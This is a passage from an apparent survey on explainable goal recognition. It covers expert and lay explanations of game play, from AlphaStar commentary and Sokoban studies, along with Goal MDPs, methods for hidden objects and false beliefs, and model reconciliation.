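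The experts disagreed most about a pylon, a support structure that AlphaStar built inside MaNa's base in their fifth game. MaNa laughed when it appeared. Artosis first thought it "about as worthless as anything could ever be". After about eight minutes of analysis, he decided that it had probably bought time for another building closer to the front and called it "a worthwhile sacrifice". MaNa, who had lost the first four games, assumed during the fifth that the odd moves were part of a "master plan", but on review decided that AlphaStar had been lucky and that the human should have won.

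Two leading experts on the game gave these competing answers to a goal recognition problem. MaNa's first answer also shows how an actor's reputation can affect the inference. The pylon would have looked like a mistake from a weaker opponent, but after losing four games to this one, MaNa saw it as part of a plan.

The experts learned the most from how many workers AlphaStar built. Players conventionally assign 16 workers to gather minerals at each base, and the game displays 16 as the target. AlphaStar often had more than 20. The shoutcasters at first treated the extra workers as slightly wasteful. As AlphaStar kept winning, Artosis began to wonder whether "all of us have been undermaking probes" (worker units). He repeatedly checked both sides' incomes and found that AlphaStar's was higher. MaNa apparently picked up the idea and had 21 workers on minerals in the exhibition game.

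Artosis suggested that the extra workers could make up for losses in an attack or move to the next base as soon as it was ready. Both are sensible reasons, but AlphaStar may not have built the workers for either of them. Penney and colleagues point out that "Why would anyone do that?" is a different question from "Why did you do that?", and an observer without access to the actor's reasoning can answer only the first. Artosis himself warned, "You don't want to just rationalize everything".

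Expert knowledge therefore both helps and hinders goal recognition. Shoutcasters can read plans quickly because competent players tend to do things in certain ways, but when an actor has found a better way, the same knowledge can make a useful move look like an error.

These findings come from three people's reactions to a 2019 system that none of them had watched before. Part of their difficulty was unfamiliarity, and their views on the workers changed within about ten games. The findings don't show that experts would still be unable to read an AI player after studying it, or that they would have the same trouble with a system that gives reasons.

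Some of the same researchers later tried to make such judgments more systematic. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts a debriefing method that the US Army developed in the 1970s. The person judging the AI first predicts what should happen in the next few rounds of a game. They then watch the rounds, describe what happened and explain why they think it happened. They see the AI's own explanation only after that. Predicting first commits people to an expectation before they know the result, which makes it harder to invent a master plan afterwards.

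The researchers tried the method with a custom StarCraft II game and an AI that predicted how the game would develop. Participants said the process helped them organize their thoughts. Those who could see the AI's predictions identified some that turned out to be wrong. AlphaStar's commentators could not do this because they never saw its predictions.

### When shoutcasters predict a goal

Much of the shoutcasters' commentary has little to do with goal recognition, since a remark like "Very good snipe there for Neeb" makes no prediction. Alshehri and colleagues therefore reused only part of the material for their own study of domain experts. They divided the remarks into six clusters and drew 50 at random from each. From these 300 they kept the 132 in which a shoutcaster was explaining what a player was trying to achieve. (They put the full collection at 1,387 remarks, compared with Penney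 and colleagues' 1,024, and don't explain the difference.)

They then labeled the questions that these remarks implicitly answered. They describe "what could happen" as the shoutcasters' main focus, which is almost inevitable in a set of predictions. More surprisingly, the shoutcasters answered "why" most often, and they also supported their predictions by answering "how".

The change is partly due to the selection, which removed most of the play-by-play remarks that had made "what" so much more common than the rest, and kept the ones in which shoutcasters had something to justify.

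The selection of remarks probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The original researchers had labeled only 33 of the 1,024 remarks as "why did" or "why didn't", so a random sample of 300 would contain about ten of them. Even if all 33 had ended up among the 132, they would make up only a quarter of the set. The definition of "why" also seems to have widened. Penney and colleagues used it for remarks that gave the reason for something a player did, while Alshehri and colleagues used it for remarks that cited past events to support the shoutcaster's prediction. A remark that a player has built a third base very early would naturally count as "what" under the first definition, but as "why" under the second if the shoutcaster uses it to predict an economic strategy.

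The two results are compatible because shoutcasters rarely explain a player's past action, but when they predict a goal, they often cite an earlier event as evidence. A goal recognizer's output is always a prediction, so these 132 remarks are the closer model for its explanations, although they come from at most 16 people, none of whom had been asked a question.

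## Which concepts recur, and do lay and expert explanations differ?

Alshehri and colleagues compared the Sokoban participants' explanations with the shoutcasters' by labeling the concepts in 828 written answers about Sokoban and 132 spoken remarks that predicted a StarCraft player's goal. They started with the categories in Malle's framework and added new ones as they read, ending up with 17 labels, or codes, grouped here by what they do in an explanation.

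| Function | Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | Causal | Cause and effect | "because it was positioned closer" |
| | Conditional | What depends on what | "if jjakji takes a 3rd" (a third base) |
| | Contrastive | A contrast between options | "blocked for any goal but 1" |
| | Temporal | Order, repetition or timing | "a very strong timing that he can hit" |
| | Spatial | Places and distances | "he has moved above it" |
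| Mental states and aims | Belief | General knowledge of the domain | "No vision on the left-hand side of the map" |
| | Preference or judgment | An assessment of an action or outcome | "he gets the perfect split" (spreads out his units well) |
| | Goal | The state the actor wants to reach | "it likely wanted to go to goal 1" |
| | Plan | Future actions | "he is going to snipe the warp prism" (destroy a transport) |
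| Evidence | Observational marker | An observation that supports the predicted goal | "Given the player's last move, box 1 belongs on goal 3" |
| Counterfactuals | Counterfactual goal | A goal the observer did not predict | "boxes have been moved away from goal one" |
| | Counterfactual plan | Actions the actor could have taken instead | "instead of building a robo in a prism" (a type of factory) |
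| | Counterfactual observational marker | An observation that speaks against another goal | "The player would have taken different steps if position 1 was the goal" |
| Objects and their properties | Object | A thing in the domain | "to build a gate" (a building that trains soldiers) |
| | Quantitative | An amount or measured value | "a turret at 90% complete" |
| | Qualitative | A quality or characteristic | "here with inferior roaches" (a type of fighter) |
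| Uncertainty | Uncertainty | Words that show doubt | "I suspect it is to push the block to goal 2" |

One sentence can contain many of these concepts. For example, one Sokoban participant noticed that the player had moved to the top of a box and concluded that the player was going to push it down to goal 2. By the definitions in the table, this explanation includes an object (the box), a spatial relation (on top), an observational marker (the player's new position), a causal link (the position led to the conclusion), a plan (the push) and a goal.

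The codes "belief" and "preference" take their names from Malle's framework but have different meanings. In Malle's framework, beliefs and values belong to the actor. Here, "belief" covers what the observer knows about the domain, and "preference" includes the observer's judgment of a move. For example, "He gets the perfect split" praises a maneuver without giving the player's reason for it. None of the 17 codes is reserved for the actor's own beliefs, such as what Jjakji knew about fighting Neeb, so the codes can't show how often people explain an action by what the actor believed.

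The introduction to the same work mentions 11 concepts, not 17, and says they came from 864 explanations. That is the number of Sokoban answers before the team removed the unusable ones, so the 11 probably describe Sokoban alone. Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, also credit the framework and both kinds of marker to a 2021 workshop paper based on a single human study, which may be the source of the smaller number. Codes added from the StarCraft remarks explain only part of the difference, because the team links just three specifically to StarCraft (quantity, quality and background knowledge), and removing those leaves 14. The team may also have split some of the original concepts, but it doesn't explain how it got from one list to the other.

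### What people use as a marker

The observational marker matters most for the rest of this subject because it became the basis of a program for explaining goal recognition. Alshehri and colleagues arrived at it by dividing the concept of belief into narrower ones. An observer believes many things about a scene but mentions only a few when explaining a goal. The marker is the "observed precondition" that most influences the prediction. This fits research they cite from psychology and philosophy, which suggests that people prefer to explain an event by a cause that seems sufficient in the circumstances.

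"Precondition" describes some markers better than others. A player must stand above a box to push it down, so the player's position supports the prediction by making the next step possible. Other markers are signs of a goal without being steps toward it. In a later study by Alshehri and colleagues, lay people judged whether ships were breaking the law, and one wrote that a vessel's "speed change" and "signal loss" needed investigating. An illegal fishing boat might slow down, but slowing down doesn't make illegal fishing possible.

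Markers and counterfactual markers are also harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. When three graduate students picked the most important moves in 15 Sokoban clips, they sometimes chose the same move to answer both "why" and "why not". In one clip, the player's second move took it away from where it would have to stand to push the boxes to the other goals. The students used that move as evidence both against those goals and for the predicted one. Alshehri and colleagues attribute such answers to confusion between the questions or a preference for one of them.

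However, the students' choice is reasonable, because when the list of goals is fixed, evidence that rules out some goals supports those that remain. If a car drives past the turn-off for the gas station, an observer can cite this as evidence against the gas station or as evidence for the supermarket. The label may depend mostly on which question the person was answering.

The table's example of a counterfactual marker, "The player would have taken different steps", has a different problem because it doesn't name an observation. The reader has to work out which steps the player took and which it should have taken. The sentence could also be an example of a counterfactual plan. A listener can learn from such an explanation that the behavior doesn't fit goal 1, but a listener who missed the important move still wouldn't know what it was.

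### From perception to explanation

Alshehri and colleagues arrange the codes in a model of how an observer gets from watching an actor to explaining its goal. They base the first part on Endsley's three-stage model of situation awareness (1995).

1. The observer perceives the objects in the scene, along with their number, qualities, positions and timing.
2. The observer reasons about what these facts mean. This involves connecting them causally with possible goals, considering what the actor could have done instead and judging the options.
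3. The observer projects the situation forward, predicting the actor's next actions with more or less confidence.

In the second part of the model, called situational conveyance, the observer puts an explanation into words. This takes further knowledge because the observer has to choose how to present the explanation, for example as a contrast between goals, a condition or a sequence of events.

A passenger watching the car from the earlier example sees the car, the turn-off and the distance between them. They reason that a driver who wanted gas would have turned, so they expect this one to continue to the supermarket. They could explain this with a contrast ("It went past the gas station"), a condition ("If it wanted gas, it would have turned back there") or a sequence ("It turned onto Main Street and has kept going since"). All three rest on the same observations and support the same conclusion,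 so a program that has found the right observation still needs a way to choose how to express it.

Position and timing appear in both parts of the model, as things the observer perceives and as ways of organizing an explanation, but each has only one code. The count for "spatial" therefore combines remarks that only give a location with remarks that argue from it.

The model usefully describes what explanations contain, but there is less evidence that it describes how people think. The team built it from the Sokoban answers and then extended it to fit the StarCraft remarks as well, so neither set could serve as an independent test. The three stages come from Endsley, and the explanations don't show whether people went through them. Someone who recognized the goal at a glance and looked for a reason afterwards could have written the same sentence as someone who went through every stage in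 order. The model also allows observers to reason from their own viewpoint or the actor's, but the team assumed for simplicity that the two are the same.

### The most frequent concepts

Objects and spatial terms are the most frequent codes, followed by plans and then observational markers. Causal links are also common. Lay people's explanations of Sokoban make up 828 of the 960 explanations, so any pooled count mostly reflects them.

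Alshehri and colleagues say objects and spatial terms came up most often because both games involve moving things around a map. It is hard to explain a Sokoban move without mentioning a box and where it is. These two codes describe the vocabulary of the explanations more than their reasoning, and they might be much less common in, for example, explanations of what someone is trying to achieve by sending a series of emails.

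They suggest that people mention plans to resolve their uncertainty about the goal. The task could also account for many of these mentions. The Sokoban participants had just predicted where the player was going, and the team kept only the shoutcasters' remarks that contained a prediction. Explanations of predictions about unfinished behavior are bound to refer to future actions fairly often.

The team calls the observational marker its most significant finding and later "the predominant concept" in explanations of goals. Markers rank fourth in frequency, however, and would still rank second, behind plans, if objects and spatial terms were set aside as vocabulary. The program the team later built explains a prediction by pointing to a marker, without describing what the actor will probably do next. The high frequency of plans is another reason to add the marker's immediate purpose (the player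 moved above the box to push it down), at least when the marker's significance isn't obvious.

### Lay and expert explanations

The two groups had a lot in common. Both referred to objects, places and future actions, and both often supported a prediction with a particular observation. Alshehri and colleagues report these differences:

- Only the Sokoban participants used counterfactual observational markers, usually in answer to "why not". The shoutcasters relied on ordinary markers even when they were dealing with an implicit "why not" question.
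- The shoutcasters added details about the quantity and quality of objects.
- The shoutcasters also added background knowledge about the game.

The expert and lay groups differed in many ways besides expertise, so expertise may not explain why experts seemed to want the evidence for a goal and precise details, while lay people seemed to want to hear why the other goals were wrong.

| | Sokoban participants | Shoutcasters |
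|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the game | An instructional video | Professional |
| Number of people | 36 | At most 16 |
| Scene | A small grid, fully visible | A large map with dozens of places to look |
| Time | As long as they liked, after the clip | A few seconds, during play |
| Form | Written, alone | Spoken, in pairs |
| Audience | Researchers who had set the task | Viewers to inform and entertain |
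| Question | "Why", "why not" or both | None |
| Explanations analyzed | All usable answers | Only remarks with a prediction |

The differences between the games are enough to explain why the StarCraft explanations give more detail about objects. A Sokoban clip has one or two interchangeable boxes, so even an expert commentator would have no differences in quality to describe. A StarCraft army can contain dozens of units of different types, and their number and quality affect what a player can attempt. Alshehri and colleagues also attribute the extra detail to StarCraft's greater complexity.

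Background knowledge is a similar case. The Sokoban participants were writing for researchers who knew the rules and could see the whole board, so they had little to add. Alshehri and colleagues say that the shoutcasters supplied facts the audience couldn't access because part of the game is hidden. That can only be part of the reason, since the game hides the map from the players, while viewers see whatever the broadcast shows. The shoutcasters may also have been filling gaps in what viewers knew about the game. In either case they were responding to their listeners' needs, and lay people can do that too. When Krarup and colleagues asked people why a rover's plan would not work, some cited the rules of the problem.

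### Evidence against other goals

The absence of counterfactual markers from the commentary is harder to dismiss, because shoutcasters could have used them. For example, a commentator could easily say that a player who builds a third base early is probably not about to attack. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that shoutcasters lacked the time and assumed their audience knew enough not to need this evidence, neither of which has to do with how experts think about goals.

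The questions may matter even more. Half of the Sokoban answers that the team collected responded to "why not", which calls for evidence against a goal. The shoutcasters spoke without being asked anything, and only six of the 1,024 remarks that Penney and colleagues analyzed addressed a "why didn't" question. At that rate, a sample of 132 remarks would contain about one that did.

Penney and colleagues' example of such a remark, about a worker whose departure ruled out one kind of early attack, is effectively a counterfactual marker, although they don't call it one. It may not have been among the 132 remarks, or the coders may have labeled it differently. Either way, it shows that experts sometimes give this kind of evidence without being asked.

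A count of zero out of 132 is also compatible with a low rate. If the remarks were independent, shoutcasters could use counterfactual markers in about 2 percent of their predictions and there would still be a one in twenty chance of finding none in the sample. The true uncertainty is greater because the remarks came from at most 16 people who were talking to each other. The result does show that this kind of evidence is rare in live commentary, but we can infer little from it about what the same experts would do if a colleague asked them why a player wasn't attacking.

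The study of suspicious ships provides some evidence about the effect of the setting, because all the participants were lay people and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had no help from a goal recognizer, one saw its predictions, and one saw both predictions and explanations. At the end, participants justified a decision in their own words, and Alshehri and colleagues analyzed 244 of these answers. Every group relied mainly on observational markers, but participants who had received explanations cited evidence against other goals more often.

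Expertise can't account for that difference. The researchers believe that the explanations prompted people to consider alternatives. A simpler possibility is that people copied what they had read, since the explanations answered "why not" as well as "why". The researchers report no statistical test of the difference, so its size is uncertain. Still, if what lay people have just seen on a screen affects how often they mention this kind of evidence, its absence from StarCraft commentary is weak evidence that lay people and experts differ.

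### The reliability of the codes

All these comparisons depend on people applying the codes consistently. The four coders agreed about 75 percent of the time on a tenth of the data, but this figure is hard to interpret because Alshehri and colleagues describe it only as percentage agreement. Suppose the coders marked each code as present or absent in every explanation, and one code was present a tenth of the time. Two people who assigned that code at random at the same rate would agree in 82 percent of cases, mostly because both had left it out, so 75 percent would be poor. If the figure covers only codes that at least one coder applied, it is much better.

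Penney and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both coders applied by the number at least one applied, so shared omissions don't count as agreement. Agreement was 80 percent for the questions that shoutcasters answered and averaged 78 percent for the content of the explanations.

Alshehri and colleagues also give no separate figures for each code. Objects are probably easy to identify, but markers and counterfactual markers may not be, because the graduate students used the same move as both. The most striking difference between the groups depends on telling those two codes apart. A coder who saw that a Sokoban answer responded to "why not" would have had a reason to choose the counterfactual label, whereas a shoutcaster's remark came with no such clue.

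### How to isolate expertise

A quick check of existing data could test whether the "why not" question explains the difference between the groups. Twelve of the Sokoban participants answered only "why", so nobody had asked them for evidence against other goals, and their explanations could be compared with the shoutcasters' remarks. If these twelve also rarely used counterfactual markers, the difference between the groups would largely disappear. If they used them often, the question could not fully explain the difference, but the game, the time pressure and the audience would remain possible causes.

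A new study could separate expertise from these other factors by recruiting experts in two domains and having everyone explain both, so that each group is expert in one domain and lay in the other. For example, experienced StarCraft players and experienced sailors could watch clips of StarCraft matches and of ships at sea, after a short briefing on the domain they didn't know. If sailors simply tend to talk more about rival goals than gamers do, they would do so in both domains, and if ship clips invite such talk, both groups would do it when explaining those clips. An effect of expertise would appear as a change in each group's explanations between its own domain and the other.

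The researchers would need to hold everything else constant or vary it deliberately. Within each domain, both groups would see the same clips, stopped at the same point, and give their explanations in the same form. The researchers would randomly assign each participant a question ("why", "why not" or just "What is going on?"), a time limit (ten seconds or several minutes) and an audience (a beginner or an expert). Experts can adapt to beginners, as in a study by Metoyer and colleagues in which experienced players taught novices a strategy game called Wargus. Penney and colleagues borrowed some of their labels from that study. The coders should not know which group wrote an explanation or which question it answered, and the researchers should report the coders' agreement on each code.

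The number of participants would matter more than the number of explanations. If each participant gave one explanation, the study would need about 80 people per group, by the usual statistical standards, to detect a rise from 20 to 40 percent in the share of explanations that use evidence against other goals. Collecting several explanations from each person would reduce that number, but 16 shoutcasters would probably still be too few, so the study would have to recruit strong amateur players as well as professionals.

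The results could lead to different designs. If experts left out evidence against rival goals only when they were short of time, a coast guard officer reviewing a case at a desk should probably receive that evidence, while an officer on watch might do better with a single observation. If they left it out only when talking to other experts, the program would need a way to identify its audience. If they preferred to leave it out under all these conditions, that would be the first good reason to give experts a different kind of explanation because they are experts.

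## What if the observer and the actor see different worlds?

A Sokoban player and the person explaining the player's moves see the same board, but in many settings the actor and the observer have less information in common. StarCraft commentators see the whole map while each player sees only part of it, and a driver at a junction may see traffic that the driver behind can't. Each party relies on a world model, its own representation of the current state, the possible actions and their costs. When the observer's world model differs from the actor's, the observer can mistake a sensible move toward one goal for a blunder or for a move toward a different goal.

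### The observer's world model

Alshehri and colleagues represent the observer's world model as a Goal Markov Decision Process (Goal MDP), a standard format for planning problems in which an action can have more than one possible result. A Goal MDP has five parts.

| Part | Meaning | In Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The ways the world could be | Positions of the player, walls, boxes and storage spots |
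| Goal states, S_G | The states that count as reaching a goal | Arrangements of boxes on storage spots |
| Actions, A | What the actor can do | Move or push up, down, left or right |
| Transition probabilities, P_a(s′ \| s) | How likely action a is to turn state s into state s′ | Pushing a box down puts it one square lower |
| Costs, C(s, a, s′) | The price of that change | A charge for every action, so fewer moves are better |

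A solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state to minimize the expected cost. For StarCraft, the team defined the same five parts more loosely. Actions range from moving one unit to carrying out a whole strategy, goals include intermediate aims as well as winning, and the cost function measures progress toward victory.

The team adds six assumptions about the observer:

1. The observer perceives a finite set of separate states and actions.
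2. The observer thinks of each action as having one definite result, and the probabilities express how confident the observer is about it.
3. The observer values actions by their cost and aims to keep costs low.
4. The observer reasons from an internal picture of the state, which may not match the state the player observes.
5. The observer can't see the player's preferences and has to rely on the player's actions.
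6. The observer has full observability, meaning access to the complete state of the environment.

Assumptions 4 and 6 can both hold, although they seem to conflict. Someone with access to the complete state ought to have a correct picture of it, but having access to a fact is different from noticing or remembering it. *Extended Goal Recognition*, which draws lessons from stage magic, uses a game called MindTrails that depends on this difference. Shuttles carry colored tokens across a grid, and the player has to assemble them in a particular arrangement. An observer could in principle see every action, but the player can perform several at once, and the observer has to remember earlier ones to work out the goal.

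StarCraft suggests another way to reconcile the assumptions. Assumption 4 compares the observer's picture with what the player observes, and a commentator's picture can be complete and correct but still differ from the player's because the player sees less.

In practice, observers can miss events even when they have access to the whole environment. One pair of shoutcasters could view any part of the game map, but only one part at a time. While their camera was on a fight at one player's base, they completely missed a second fight at the opponent's base. Outside games, observers often lack full observability. For example, an officer tracking a fishing boat loses sight of it when its signal drops out.

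A Goal MDP also can't represent doubt about the current state, because its probabilities describe only the results of actions. An observer who has forgotten whether a box is already in the corner can't express that. Partially observable MDPs solve this by adding a probability for each state the world might be in, and in 2011 Ramírez and Geffner extended goal recognition to actors who plan this way. But *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) points out that this method requires the observer to be able to compute what the actor believes. Observers often don't know what the actor believes.

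### Two viewpoints on the actor

Alshehri and colleagues describe two ways of reasoning about an actor, which they take from *Computing Social Behaviours Using Agent Models* (Felli, Miller and colleagues, 2015). In stereotypical reasoning, observers consider what they would have done themselves. In empathetic reasoning, they put themselves in the actor's position and consider what the actor would do.

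The original definitions are slightly different. Felli and colleagues illustrate them with a story in which a peasant goes looking for the White Knight, a trustworthy champion, to help him kill a monster. He meets the Black Knight and mistakes him for the White Knight. The peasant can't see whether the monster is awake, so he depends on the knight to signal with a whistle.

The Black Knight could predict what the peasant will do through stereotypical reasoning, by applying a simple rule about peasants, such as that they get scared when a monster is awake. This rule doesn't depend on what a knight would do. To reason empathetically, he would start from the beliefs he attributes to the peasant, including the false belief that the Black Knight is the White Knight, and work out what follows using the peasant's way of thinking. The peasant trusts the White Knight to keep him out of danger, so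 he may well act on a signal that he should doubt.

How an observer reasons matters when the observer and actor see different things. Observers who ask what they themselves would have done will use their own map. Observers who apply a rule about a type of person use that type's habits, which may not suit the situation. Only observers who reason empathetically start from what this particular actor believes.

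The StarCraft commentary contains both kinds, though its examples are hard to sort. Alshehri and colleagues classify "It might just do old classic seven gate" as stereotypical. The remark refers to a well-known strategy, so it is closer to the original idea of a rule about how players behave than to the idea of what the commentator would do. Their empathetic example is "you do something to try to force them", where "you" could mean this player or players in general.

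Commentators often combined the two viewpoints when a plan failed or was inefficient. One said a player was "going to look for a run by here with this scan" but was "unfortunately unable to find it" because an enemy unit was in the way. (A run-by slips units past the defenders, and a scan briefly reveals part of the map.) The commentator explained the move by what the player hoped for, and the failure by what the commentator could see.

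An explanation of a failed plan needs both the actor's view and the observer's, because the plan usually made sense in the actor's world model and went wrong in the real world. The actor's view alone doesn't account for the failure, while the observer's view alone makes the actor look foolish and may leave the goal unexplained.

Experts also check what the actor can see. Penney and colleagues saw shoutcasters switch to one player's restricted view 36 times, 29 of them to assess that player's scouting. In one screenshot, the Red player has put up a building, but Blue's nearest unit is slightly too far away to reveal it. A commentator looking at the full map might wonder why Blue isn't responding, but switching to Blue's view would show that Blue can't see the building.

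The switch shows only what a player can see at that moment. A player may remember a building that has since gone out of sight, or guess that one exists because the opponent has saved enough money for it. The shoutcaster has to combine the player's view with the history of the game to know what the player believes.

Despite these findings, when Alshehri and colleagues built their explanation program, XGR (eXplainable Goal Recognition), they kept their simplifying assumption that the actor's mental state is the same as the observer's. They call this a "local perspective", but Felli and colleagues use that phrase for one agent's own view, which includes separate models of the other agents and of what they think of that agent. XGR has no separate model of the actor, so it can't represent an actor who is mistaken or who knows more than the observer.

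### A bridge that is out

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a driver is heading for either A or B, and the shortest way to A crosses a bridge. The observer knows the bridge is out, but the driver doesn't. The observer sees the driver take three steps toward the bridge and applies Mirroring's rule, which scores each goal by dividing the length of the shortest route to it by the length of the shortest route that includes the observed steps. The lengths are invented and could be in minutes.

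| | A, observer's map | B, observer's map | A, driver's map | B, driver's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Cheapest route including the three steps | 14 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Score | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Probability | 43% | 57% | 57% | 43% |

The three steps lie on the best route to A on the driver's map. On the observer's map, anyone going to A would have to come back and take the long way round, so the steps waste six minutes, compared with only two on a trip to B. The driver is doing exactly what someone who wanted A and hadn't heard about the bridge would do, and this leads the recognizer to rank B first.

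An explanation program that relies on the observer's map would make this worse. If someone asked "Why not A?", its answer could be that a driver going to A would have taken the long way round instead of heading toward the bridge. That would sound convincing to anyone who knew the bridge was out. The better answer is that the driver is going to A and thinks the bridge is open. This answer combines a desire with a belief, as ordinary explanations do in Malle's framework, but here the belief is false.

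The error could continue after the driver reaches the river and turns around. The driver still wants to get to A and has only changed their mind about the route. But a recognizer with a single fixed map cannot represent the driver learning something, so the return trip may look like a change of goal.

### When the actor sees more

The observer can also lack information that the actor has, a problem Hanna and colleagues study in driving. In their main example, a self-driving car sees another car stop and leave a gap ahead of it. The other driver might be making room for the self-driving car to merge. But the driver might also want to turn across the oncoming lane, without having signaled, and be waiting for a car that a building hides from the self-driving car. If the self-driving car wrongly assumes the gap is meant for it and merges, it may cause a collision.

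For a driver who wants to turn, stopping on an empty road is a waste of time, so a recognizer that doesn't know about the oncoming car will treat the stop as evidence against the turn. Hanna and colleagues' algorithm, GOFI (Goal and Occluded Factor Inference), instead considers every combination of a goal g and an arrangement z of hidden objects:

L(observed path | g, z) = exp(β × (c*(g, z) − c⁺(g, z)))

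P(g, z | observed path) ∝ L(observed path | g, z) × p(g) × p(z)

Here c* is the cost of the lowest-cost plan to g if the hidden objects are arranged as in z, and c⁺ is the cost of the observed path plus its lowest-cost continuation. The difference between them is the waste, and β controls how heavily the rule penalizes it. p(g) and p(z) are the probabilities the observer assigns before seeing the driver's behavior. If z includes an oncoming car, waiting is part of the lowest-cost way to turn, so the rule doesn't penalize it.

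The program has to infer the goal and the hidden object together. Even if the two were unrelated before the car stopped, evidence for one now changes the probability of the other. For instance, if the driver switches on a turn signal, an oncoming car becomes more likely.

Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenarios, each with one hidden object, one other car and two possible goals. The hidden object was a stopped car in two scenarios, a pedestrian in another and an oncoming car in the fourth. GOFI started with a 10 percent probability that the object was there. They compared it with an otherwise identical goal recognizer that did not consider hidden objects. The simpler recognizer gave the true goal a lower probability than GOFI did, and in one scenario it settled on the wrong goal, which GOFI never did. GOFI also led to fewer collisions. In another version of three of the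 scenarios, the self-driving car could eventually see the object. With GOFI, the car avoided every collision because it could prepare for the object earlier, but with the simpler recognizer it still had some.

Considering hidden objects made GOFI less accurate than the simpler recognizer in two further tests where nothing was hidden. GOFI also needs a list of places where something might be hidden. Ten such places give 1,024 possible arrangements. The algorithm computes two plans for every combination of goal and arrangement, so three goals would require 6,144 plans. Hanna and colleagues suggest computing them in parallel.

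GOFI's output includes something nobody has observed, which matters for explanation. "It stopped" is an accurate observational marker for the turn, but a poor explanation for someone looking at an apparently empty road. "It's probably waiting for a car behind that building" supplies the missing reason. The program should make clear that it has inferred the car and not seen it, since a listener could easily take the statement as a report of an observation.

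### Inferring beliefs along with goals

GOFI assumes that the other driver sees the hidden object and responds sensibly to it, so it would not solve the bridge problem, where the driver's belief is wrong. A recognizer for that case has to treat the driver's belief as another unknown, as some cognitive science models of how people understand one another do. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) models how people jointly attribute beliefs and desires to an actor. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also includes what the actor has perceived.

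GOFI's formula illustrates the idea if z stands for the driver's belief about the bridge instead of a hidden object. With β set to 1, A's probability is 2 percent under the observer's map alone and 88 percent under the driver's. This rule penalizes waste much more heavily than the cost ratio does, so using the wrong map causes a larger error. The table shows the results when the program considers both beliefs. A and B are equally likely beforehand, and the last two columns start from different probabilities that the driver thinks the bridge is open.

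| Goal and belief | Waste | Likelihood | If 50% of drivers think it is open | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, thinks the bridge is open | 0 | 1 | 79% | 42% |
| B, thinks the bridge is open | 2 | 0.135 | 11% | 6% |
| A, knows it is out | 6 | 0.002 | under 1% | 1% |
| B, knows it is out | 2 | 0.135 | 11% | 51% |

If half of all drivers haven't heard about the bridge, the program infers that this one is probably going to A. If only a tenth haven't heard, B is still more likely, but A has a 43 percent chance and the probability that the driver is unaware rises from 10 to 48 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of unaware drivers, which should be high for a bridge that collapsed an hour ago and low for one that has been closed for a year.

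Almost all of A's probability comes from the case in which the driver thinks the bridge is open, so an explanation of A that left out this belief would omit the assumption that makes A likely. Evidence about what the driver has seen could settle whether the driver holds the belief. If the driver has just passed a sign saying "Bridge closed", the false belief becomes much less likely. Shoutcasters look for the same kind of evidence when they check what a player's scouts have seen.

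Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, represent beliefs in logic. They turn recognition into an epistemic planning problem, in which the state includes what agents believe as well as what is true, and solve it with existing epistemic planners. In the bridge example, the state would include "the driver believes the bridge is open" separately from the fact that the bridge is out. This approach should suit actions whose purpose is to learn something. Sending a worker across a StarCraft map to look at the enemy base brings in no resources, so the trip would count as waste if the planner tracked only physical facts, but it is a step toward a goal if the state includes what the player knows.

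These methods require the designer to specify which beliefs an actor might hold. The table lists only two possible beliefs about one bridge. A real driver could be wrong about opening hours, one-way streets, the price of gas or the location of the supermarket, and each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations.

### Errors in the domain description

In the cases so far, one party has had an accurate model of the domain. Sometimes the recognizer's domain description is incomplete or inaccurate, and nobody knows exactly where. Pereira (2020) considers two forms of this problem in the doctoral thesis *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*.

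In an incomplete discrete model, the designer marks some preconditions and effects of actions as possible instead of known. For example, driving from one bank to the other might require a permit. Pereira adapted the landmark method, which looks for the essential steps toward each goal, to account for these possibilities. To test the adapted method, he removed information from complete domain descriptions and added possible preconditions and effects. At most levels of incompleteness, it did better than the original.

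A program builds an approximate continuous model by learning from past observations how actions change the world, so the model's predictions contain errors. Pereira adapted existing probabilistic recognizers, including Mirroring, to use these models and studied how the errors affected recognition.

This work makes recognizers less dependent on a perfect description, but it still uses one description for everyone. Marking the bridge as "possibly open" would express the designer's doubt, but in the example the observer and the driver are certain of opposite things. A possible precondition could still improve an explanation by making it more cautious. For example, a coast guard officer might want to know that a prediction of illegal fishing assumes that boats in the area don't need to avoid strong tides.

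### Correcting the listener's picture

A program can have the right model and still give a confusing explanation if the listener's model is different. Researchers who study how to explain plans call this the model reconciliation problem, which Chakraborti and colleagues introduced in 2017. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the problem formally in terms of the planning agent's model, the agent's approximation of the human's model, and a plan that is optimal in the agent's model but seems poor to the human. An explanation is a set of facts to add to or remove from the human's model so that the plan becomes optimal there too, and the aim is to find the smallest such set.

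Kumar and colleagues divide these corrections into two types. Domain-based explanations correct the human's beliefs about actions, such as what an action requires or does. Problem-based explanations correct beliefs about the starting situation or the goal. Suppose a navigation system takes the long way to A because the bridge is out, and a passenger who hasn't heard about the bridge objects. "The bridge is out" is then a complete problem-based explanation, and the system doesn't need to describe the rest of the route.

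Goal recognition adds a complication because the recognizer is explaining someone else's behavior. Suppose the observer knows the bridge is out and asks why the recognizer predicts A. The explanation needs to correct the observer's idea of the driver's map, since the observer's own map is already correct. "The driver thinks the bridge is open" does that. Model reconciliation could be adapted to produce this answer by comparing the recognizer's estimate of the actor's world model with the observer's idea of it. Both would be uncertain, whereas in the original problem the agent at least knows its own model.

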